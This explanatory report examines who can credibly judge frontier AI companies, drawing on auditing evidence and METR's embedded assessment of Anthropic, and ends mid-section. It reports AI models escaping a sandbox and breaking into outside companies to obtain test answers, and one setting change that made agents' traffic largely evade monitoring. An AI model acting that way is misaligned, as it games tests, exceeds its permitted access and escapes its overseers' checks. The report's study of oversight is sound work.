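# Which institutions are credibly placed to judge the conduct of powerful AI companies

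## What does it mean to judge an AI company, and who does it?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their conduct includes how they train and test their models, what they let those models do inside the company, how they react when something goes wrong, and what they tell the public about it. Many institutions judge that conduct. Some are official, such as regulators, courts and legislatures. Others are private, including testing organisations, auditors, universities, churches, newspapers, campaign groups, and the companies' own trustees and staff. Here, "judge" means any body that reaches a verdict on a company's conduct, whether or not the verdict is binding.

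Nearly all of these judges are at a disadvantage because a frontier developer knows far more about its models, accidents and decisions than anyone outside it. Most public knowledge of its conduct comes from the company itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the details of how these systems are built, evaluated and safeguarded "largely opaque" to users, insurers, investors and policymakers.

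In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a sandbox (a sealed test environment), reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman and Hadfield are both advocates who want Congress to license private verifiers. Their claim fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. By their own account, Hugging Face's security staff had noticed suspicious activity, so Hugging Face could have disclosed the break-in itself, whereas nobody detected the break-ins by Anthropic's models until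 Anthropic searched its records.

The law already requires AI companies to disclose some information. The European Union's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office, and two days for the gravest, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In both cases, though, the company writes the document. When OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline. Two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face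 break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and according to one of them, the company refused to answer.

### The case against self-assessment

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why a company's published assessment of itself falls short, even if the company holds the evidence. First, a close-knit team tends towards groupthink, even in a perfectly honest company. Its members keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together, until some kinds of failure become hard to mention. Second, a company competing for capability and market share has an incentive to release its model, yet it also decides whether that model is too risky to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early.

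Freedman and Hadfield, writing as advocates, cite Boeing as a firm that does not decide alone whether a plane may fly. Brundage and colleagues, who specialize in auditing, use Boeing's 737 MAX disasters to show what happens when a regulator defers too far to a manufacturer's self-certification. Their reading is more useful because it shows that a company can do much of the judging even when an outside judge formally exists.

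Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". This risks bias and also limits standardisation. Without common tests, a reader has no good way to tell a careful company from a careless one.

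Self-assessment is still useful because internal teams have access and product knowledge that outsiders lack. A company is also more believable when it publishes an embarrassing fact about itself than when it publishes a flattering one. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work "where appropriate", and Brundage and colleagues also regard auditing as a complement to internal safety work. The two positions differ on who decides when outside review is appropriate. Here the incentive argument seems hard to answer, because a company has most reason to find review inappropriate when it expects a bad result. Outsiders can have biased incentives too, especially when the company pays them.

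### Four kinds of judgment

People use "judging" for at least four different activities, and a body that is good at one may be useless at another.

The most basic form of judgement is establishing facts. After the Hugging Face break-in, two research organisations, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what its agents had done. OpenAI had asked for the analysis and, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, confined it to events between 7 and 13 July. A finding of this kind establishes what happened within those dates. It is not a condemnation of the company, and it doesn't clear the company of anything that happened outside that period.

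Judging conduct requires a standard as well as facts. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed its section on AI research and development, asking whether the evidence supported the conclusion. The reviewers thought it did not. One reason was that the section relied on a staff survey whose sample size, wording and framing made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's finding was about the quality of Anthropic's argument and did not show that its models were dangerous, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true.

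A moral verdict is a judgment that someone behaved well or badly. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, said the Hugging Face affair was about OpenAI's "lack of responsibility". She rejected the account of machines gone rogue, which she thinks lets the company escape blame. Her verdict depends on the factual claim that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident, so anyone testing the verdict has to test that claim first.

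The fourth activity is imposing a binding consequence. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation from late 2025, reported that OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Journalists can describe those deaths and researchers can study the product's design, but only a court can order the company to pay damages. The court applies liability law, which may excuse conduct that a moralist would condemn.

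These activities can form a chain. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The definition was written for European government but applies well to AI companies. It excludes mere transparency, since a company can publish a great deal without any particular body questioning it. It also includes judges without formal powers. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, often expose mismanagement that they cannot correct and leave it to parliament to act. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence.

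### Five properties of a judge

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, and described auditors by their independence, resources, competence and access. They left out publication and enforcement for brevity. A comparison that also covers courts and churches has to include both, and has to ask who gave each body the job. That suggests five properties, with resources counted as part of competence.

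A judge is independent if it is free from influences that could bias its verdict. The usual threat is a conflict of interest, a relationship that could bias the judge, whether or not it does. One common form is a financial stake, which is anything of monetary value that the judge gains or loses depending on its verdict, including fees, shares, grants and job prospects.

Access is what the judge is allowed to see, which can include unreleased models, internal data, documents and staff. Competence is having the skill to understand that material and enough people, money and computing power to review it in time.

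A judge's mandate is the source and scope of its authority. It can come from a statute, a contract or a company charter, and some judges appoint themselves. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. The auditor's mandate comes from the act and is limited to its requirements.

Finally, judges differ in their power to publish or punish. A weak judge may face a redaction right, which is the company's contractual right to remove confidential material from the judge's report. The company may stretch that right to cover material that is merely awkward. The strongest judges have fines, injunctions and the power of compulsion, which is the legal power to obtain documents or testimony from an unwilling company.

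### Being right, being accepted and looking impartial

Credibility is how far a verdict deserves to be believed as fact. Legitimacy is acceptance by those affected that a body has the right to judge. A leaked analysis by an anonymous engineer might be entirely credible but have no legitimacy. An elected legislature has a strong claim to question a powerful company even if few legislators could read the company's code.

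A body's legitimacy also depends on who accepts it as a judge. OpenAI accepted METR and Redwood as investigators when it invited them in, but it could not accept them on behalf of Hugging Face or the users of OpenAI's products. A body whose claim to judge is accepted has standing. The term is used here more broadly than legal standing, which is the right to bring a lawsuit.

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to decide which of several rival experts to believe: the arguments each side makes, how many other experts agree, what qualified people say about the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Several of these are in short supply for judging verdicts on AI companies. Outside evaluation is new, so track records are short. Formal credentials are also scarce, and Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation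 programme for auditors in January 2026. Laypeople therefore have to rely heavily on interests and biases, which are often the easiest for an outsider to check.

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, requires auditors to be independent in both mind and appearance. GAO is the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress. Independence of mind means that no outside influence compromises the auditor's professional judgment. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead "a reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that this judgment had been compromised. An auditor can have one without the other. An auditor who owns shares in the company may still judge it fairly, and one with no visible ties may be hoping for a job there.

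METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models. Outsiders cannot tell whether this influences its judgment, and METR discloses the arrangement so that readers can judge for themselves how it looks.

GAO also lists non-financial pressures, including improper limits on the scope of the work, unreasonable deadlines, and authority to overrule the auditor on what the report says. The words "improper" and "unreasonable" matter because some limits and deadlines are legitimate. For example, restricting an inquiry to a seven-day period may be a sensible way to focus it or a way to keep investigators from examining what happened afterward, and readers can't tell which from the dates alone.

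### Who the judges are

The main kinds of judge differ in where their authority comes from and in what they most obviously lack. The least familiar kind is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government would license to certify that AI developers meet set standards. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US Congress, would create IVOs.

| Kind of judge | Where its authority comes from | What it most obviously lacks |
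|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test models or review safety practices) | The company's invitation and their own technical reputation | Mandate |
| Licensed auditors, including IVOs | A statute or government licence | Independence, if the company picks and pays them |
| Regulators and government testing institutes | Legislation or executive decision | Competence, in the sense of enough specialist staff |
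| Courts, attorneys general and legislatures | Constitutions, statutes and elections | Technical competence |
| Company trustees and boards | The company's charter and corporate law | Independence |
| Company staff | First-hand knowledge and, in some places, whistleblower law | Power to publish or punish |
| The United Nations scientific panel on AI | A decision of the member states | Access |
| Churches | Religious teaching and the trust of believers | Technical competence |
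| Universities | Scholarly reputation and peer review | Access |
| Watchdog groups | Public argument and their supporters | Mandate |
| The press | Readers' trust and the legal protection of free speech | Access, except through sources and leaks |

### Why the properties pull against each other

It would be convenient if a judge could just collect all five properties. In practice, gaining one often costs another.

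Evaluators generally depend on AI companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Most see only what ordinary customers see, according to Brundage and colleagues. Deeper access can improve an evaluation. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found that changing a single setting made the agents' traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also set the terms. Charnock and colleagues, who favour this kind of inspection, mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says independence is difficult to secure because evaluations are costly, technically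 complex and often dependent on privileged access.

Reviewing AI companies only with their consent is more a custom of the industry than a necessity. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work on site under legal authority, and Khlaaf has argued, in remarks reproduced by the AI Now Institute, that if reviewers can get into nuclear and aircraft systems despite intellectual property, "it can be done for A.I. providers". That seems right as far as secrecy goes, since other industries already use locked review rooms and company-managed devices. But nuclear inspection still depends partly on consent, because the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's agreement to each inspector it sends, partly to protect industrial secrets.

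Expertise can also compromise independence. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, as Freedman and Hadfield observe, so the people best able to judge a developer have often worked for one, hold shares in one or could expect a good offer from one. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that the organisation must compete directly with the companies for staff who can follow their increasingly complex safety arguments. Khlaaf's authority rests partly on her years at OpenAI, which a critic could see as a source of expertise or of a grievance. Rules can help, such as the requirement that certain senior US bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, but they also make the job less attractive to people who are already scarce. Governments can hire their own experts instead, but Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need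 hundreds of them.

Evaluators can also lose their independence by working with a company for a long time. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators inside the companies continuously, because the systems change too fast for occasional visits. The Yellow Book, however, treats a long association between senior auditors and the organisation they audit as a threat to independence in itself. At worst, the association leads to capture, in which judges come to serve the interests of those they judge.

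Power can also reduce access. An evaluator's records may end up in court, and a federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While inspection remains voluntary, a developer can avoid these legal risks by refusing to let evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may respond by admitting fewer evaluators or showing them less.

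## Does a financial stake spoil a judge's verdict?

Suppose 20% of AI companies have deficient safeguards and outsiders can't tell which ones. A strict judge reviews 1,000 companies and passes 760 of the 800 sound ones (95%) and 40 of the 200 deficient ones (20%). Of the 800 companies that pass, 40 are deficient, so a company that passes has a 5% chance of being deficient, down from 20% before the review.

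A friendly judge, one that takes fees from the companies and hopes they will hire it again, might instead pass 99% of sound companies and 90% of deficient ones. It would then pass 972 companies, 180 of them deficient, so a pass would lower the chance that a company is deficient only from 20% to about 18.5%. Someone who ignored the pass would be almost as well informed. But the judge would also fail 28 companies, 20 of them deficient, so a fail would raise that chance to about 71%.

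A hostile judge, perhaps one with ties to a competitor, errs in the opposite direction, failing 60% of sound companies and 95% of deficient ones. As a result, 670 companies fail, but only 190 of them are deficient. A fail from this judge raises the chance that a company is deficient to about 28%, while a pass lowers it to 3%, so its pass is more reassuring than the strict judge's.

| Judge | Chance of deficiency after a pass | Chance of deficiency after a fail | Companies failed, out of 1,000 |
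|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 80% | 200 |
| Friendly | 18.5% | 71% | 28 |
| Hostile | 3% | 28% | 670 |

The value of a verdict depends on how much more often the judge gives it to companies that deserve it than to those that don't. The friendly judge fails deficient companies ten times as often as sound ones, but it passes sound companies only 1.1 times as often as deficient ones. A biased judge's verdict is therefore most informative when it goes against the judge's interest.

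This doesn't make a friendly judge a good one. Its failing verdicts are informative but rare, and it passes 180 of the 200 deficient companies. To correct for a judge's bias, readers also need to know its direction and approximate size.

Stock analysts in the 1990s closely resembled the friendly judge. Many worked for banks that were seeking business from the companies whose shares the analysts rated. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, reports that their "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 early in the decade and 50 to 1 by the end. The friendly judge's ratio of passes to fails is about 35 to 1.

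### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Environmental auditing provides the best test of whether a different arrangement produces more honest verdicts. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay an auditor to examine their emissions each year, and to send the audit to the regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

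*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial, run with the regulator, of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and had staff from engineering colleges make unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

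The existing system was nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Many auditors probably hadn't taken full measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000.

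Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The calculation above can be roughly repeated with the trial's figures. At plants under the old system, about 44% of readings across all pollutants actually exceeded the limit. If all the auditors' errors favoured the plants, a reported pass lowered the chance of a violation only to about 34%. Under the new system, a pass lowered it from about 38% to about 8%.

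Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations where they were assigned at random and paid from the pool. This is perhaps the most telling result, because it rules out the explanation that the new scheme attracted more honest auditors.

The researchers changed everything in the trial at once, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from breaking the financial tie and how much from the repeat measurements. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could take a higher fee and write the same report, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. The trial is therefore better evidence for giving auditors a financial stake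 in accuracy than for removing their financial stake entirely.

### Bond ratings

A credit rating is a verdict on how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read their ratings, but both switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds. S&P switched in July 1974, four years after Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap as a natural experiment in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

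While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's had rated the same bonds, a general change in the market can't explain the rise. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, those that probably brought in higher fees or had lower credit quality.

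Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at a fifth of a rating category, a modest effect that cut an issuer's borrowing cost by about a tenth of a percentage point. The higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. But if S&P was only correcting that harshness, it had no obvious reason to do so mainly where the fees were larger.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the arrangement, arguing that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage-backed markets at the centre of the 2008 crisis. This finding doesn't rule out inflated ratings, because an agency can inflate every grade and still rank the bonds correctly. A correct ranking may be enough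 for an investor choosing between two bonds, but someone who wants to know whether a company clears a safety threshold needs the grade itself to be accurate.

### Drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and others, pooled evidence from 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. Lundh and his co-authors rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions.

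The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of them and better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A study can therefore pass these checks and still be part of a biased body of evidence.

In a sample of psychiatric drug trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024). Oostrom found that companies sponsor trials of better drugs and test them against weaker rivals, and so compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded solely by Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

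Most of this gap came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller from 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other norms were changing at the same time. The published record could therefore mislead even if every published trial was accurate.

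Not every study finds that sponsorship matters. IFLScience's *Industry-Funded Drug Trials Produce More Positive Findings* describes a sample of trials in which the lead investigators' personal financial ties were associated with positive results but company funding of the trial was not. This is one sample against a large review, but it is a reason to ask about reviewers' own shares and consultancies as well as their employer's income.

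### How the bias gets in

Bribery could explain some of what happened in Gujarat, but a financial stake can bias a verdict without any bribe. The simplest way is through repeat business, because a reviewer that fails a client may lose next year's fee and sometimes other work, such as the consulting that Enron's auditor did for Enron. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* found that Moody's and Fitch earned larger fees and gained market share after they recalibrated their ratings in a way that gave clients better grades.

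A company can also get a lenient verdict by choosing a lenient judge. Suppose every judge is honest, but half are as strict as the strict judge above and half are as lenient as the friendly one. A deficient company then passes 55% of the time with a randomly assigned judge, and 90% of the time if it chooses the judge. This is true no matter who pays the fee, so a neutral fund would not solve the problem if companies still picked their own judges.

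Bias is hardest to police when judges don't notice it in themselves. Cain writes that research suggests the bias from a conflict of interest is more often unintentional, although most people think of such a conflict as a temptation to lie. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) describes an experiment that demonstrated this kind of bias. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, and misled them about who had hired them. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. Because the researchers had assigned the sides, lawyers choosing sympathetic experts could not have caused the gap.

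The experts did not think the result applied to them. Daniel Murrie, one of the researchers, recalled in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that public-sector experts blamed private practitioners and older experts blamed younger ones. A reviewer's sincere belief that it is impartial is therefore weak evidence that it is.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The most common remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that readers can discount the verdict. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this remedy with jars of coins. Students acting as estimators saw each jar briefly from about three feet away and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jar closely and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high.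 The researchers told only some of the estimators about this second arrangement.

Advisers with no conflict suggested values about $0.80 above their own private estimates. Those with an undisclosed conflict went $3.32 above, and those with a disclosed conflict $7.10 above. Estimators discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough, and their average error rose from $5.14 without disclosure to $6.69 with it. Their earnings also fell, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

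Cain acknowledges that the experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. A follow-up in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people could judge better. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict about $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict about $255,000. Again, estimators earned less when they knew about the conflict.

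The likely explanations are that advisers exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and that they feel free to mislead people they have warned. Disclosure can also pressure people to follow the advice (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*). When conflicted advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries, 52% of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but refusing it felt like accusing the adviser. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could choose in private.

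Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments tend to make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. For published verdicts on AI companies, the social pressure probably matters little, because readers never meet the reviewer. But readers still have difficulty knowing how much to discount a verdict for a conflict such as METR's free use of the companies' models. Disclosure helps more when people can compare a conflicted opinion with an unconflicted one, though Loewenstein and colleagues found that even this worked only under nearly ideal conditions.

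### Judges with no money at stake

A judge with no conflict of interest can still be useless if it understands little about AI. Such a judge might pass 70% of sound companies and 60% of deficient ones. A pass would then lower the chance that a company is deficient from 20% to about 18%, hardly better than a pass from the friendly judge. A fail would raise it only to 25%, which is less informative than a fail from the hostile judge. Gujarat's court created the private audits because state inspections seemed to have failed.

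Money is only one kind of interest. Loewenstein and colleagues include power and status in their definition of a conflict of interest, and the forensic experts changed their scores according to the side they thought they were on. We can fairly safely infer that ideology and professional rivalry work in a similar way. A campaign group has a reason to find fault if its supporters expect it to. Scholars who have publicly predicted disaster, or dismissed the danger for years, have a reason to reach verdicts that match their earlier views. All these verdicts deserve as much skepticism as a paid auditor's, even when they are popular.

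Such interests also make it harder to tell which verdicts go against a judge's interest. An evaluator might need a company's goodwill for access but depend on donors who fear AI. If it published a harsh report, it might lose its access but please its donors. The two pressures might roughly cancel out, or one might outweigh the other, and readers can't tell which from the evaluator's accounts.

Reputation gives a judge a reason to be honest, because its verdicts lose most of their value once it is known for selling them. When John Moody published the first letter grades for railroad bonds in 1909, no regulation gave them any force, and investors could have worked out most of them from public information. Yet Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that yields rose on bonds that he graded lower than the market had. A rater with that kind of influence has reason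 to protect it. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But they also note that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without oversight, even in markets with only a few large firms.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Audits of AI companies should be biased in the same direction as pollution audits, because the bias comes from the company choosing and paying its judge. Duflo and colleagues believe the problem exists in every market for third-party audits. It could be worse in AI, where there are few frontier developers and losing one client could badly hurt an evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list heavy reliance on one company's contracts among the threats to independence. Even an evaluator that charges nothing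 could lose its access to the company's models.

The effects may not be the same size in AI evaluation. Gujarat's audits sold for less than they cost to do, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed before the reform that the results were unreliable. AI evaluators start from a much better position, so a reform would have less to fix. Bond ratings from the 1970s are also very different from reviews of a company's safeguards.

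Checking a judge's work is also harder in AI. In Gujarat a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, typically ten days later, and compare it with a legal limit. A second evaluator could rerun a test of what a model can do, provided the company kept that version available. But whether the company's safeguards are good enough is a matter of judgment on which honest experts may disagree, so bias can influence the verdict more easily. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises research suggesting that experts may be more inclined to favour their own side when the evidence is poor.

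Concern for reputation also probably restrains judges of AI companies less than it restrains credit rating agencies. When a bond defaults, investors can look back at its rating. A deficient AI company may go years without a serious accident, and the judge that wrongly passed it would keep its good reputation.

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. The Gujarat trial used similar assignment and central payment, but it can't show that these would have worked without the repeat measurements. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence on alternative payment models too limited to recommend any one.

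More honest reports cut average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, but nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, whose electricity the regulator was most likely to cut off. Plants slightly over the limit faced milder penalties and hardly changed. An AI developer that expects no penalty for a bad verdict similarly has little reason to change, however honest its judge.

The lesson from drug trials may be the easiest to apply. If a company can stop an evaluator from publishing an unwelcome result, the public record will make the company look better than it is, even when every published evaluation is accurate. Registering evaluations before anyone knows the results would at least let outsiders count the ones that were never published.

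## Can outside evaluators judge the companies that let them in?

A third-party evaluator needs a frontier developer's agreement to examine it from the inside. The company decides what the evaluator's staff may see, for how long and for what purpose, and the staff promise to keep confidential material secret. The company reads the evaluator's draft report and can remove confidential material, or ask the evaluator to. The evaluator then publishes what is left, and it needs the company's consent again before it can do another assessment.

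These agreements used to focus on the models. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it had them test for abilities such as deception and hacking. Such tests require little more than access to the model. To judge the company's conduct, evaluators also need its training records, its monitoring logs, and interviews with the people who made the decisions.

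In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face break-in came out, the leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic did so first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites similar calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord, which commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators.

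Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but it can show it to people who then report their conclusions. It also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The last condition is hard to meet in full, because an organisation that studies frontier developers from the inside depends on them for access.

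### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what deep access can produce. It examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Some people in the field fear that AI systems will eventually build more powerful successors with little human help, at a speed nobody can control.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work came before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which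 it used mostly for data analysis.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get the chance.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. AP (2026) reported it more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

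Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) also stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The benchmarks alone are therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the earlier rate.

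METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work.

Inside access improved the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could explain their scores as a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models, which outsiders would not have had, make that explanation much less plausible.

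### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping other AI developers move faster.

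METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The undisclosed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of it was hard even to describe without revealing information Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. A rival could learn a lot from knowing what slows or speeds up Anthropic's research, and a faster race would probably be bad for safety. But the same information is also commercially valuable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and defended them partly by saying the details were commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacting served safety and how much served the business. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing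 it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. It seems safer to treat the redactions as a reason to be less certain either way.

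METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the work. The check would have examined how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not hiding a bad result. But this was the part of the assessment that came closest to judging the company's priorities. Its cancellation bears on METR's independence because a company that can cancel a check midway has a good deal of control over what the public learns.

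The other disclosure was that one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### What Anthropic told METR and what it told the public

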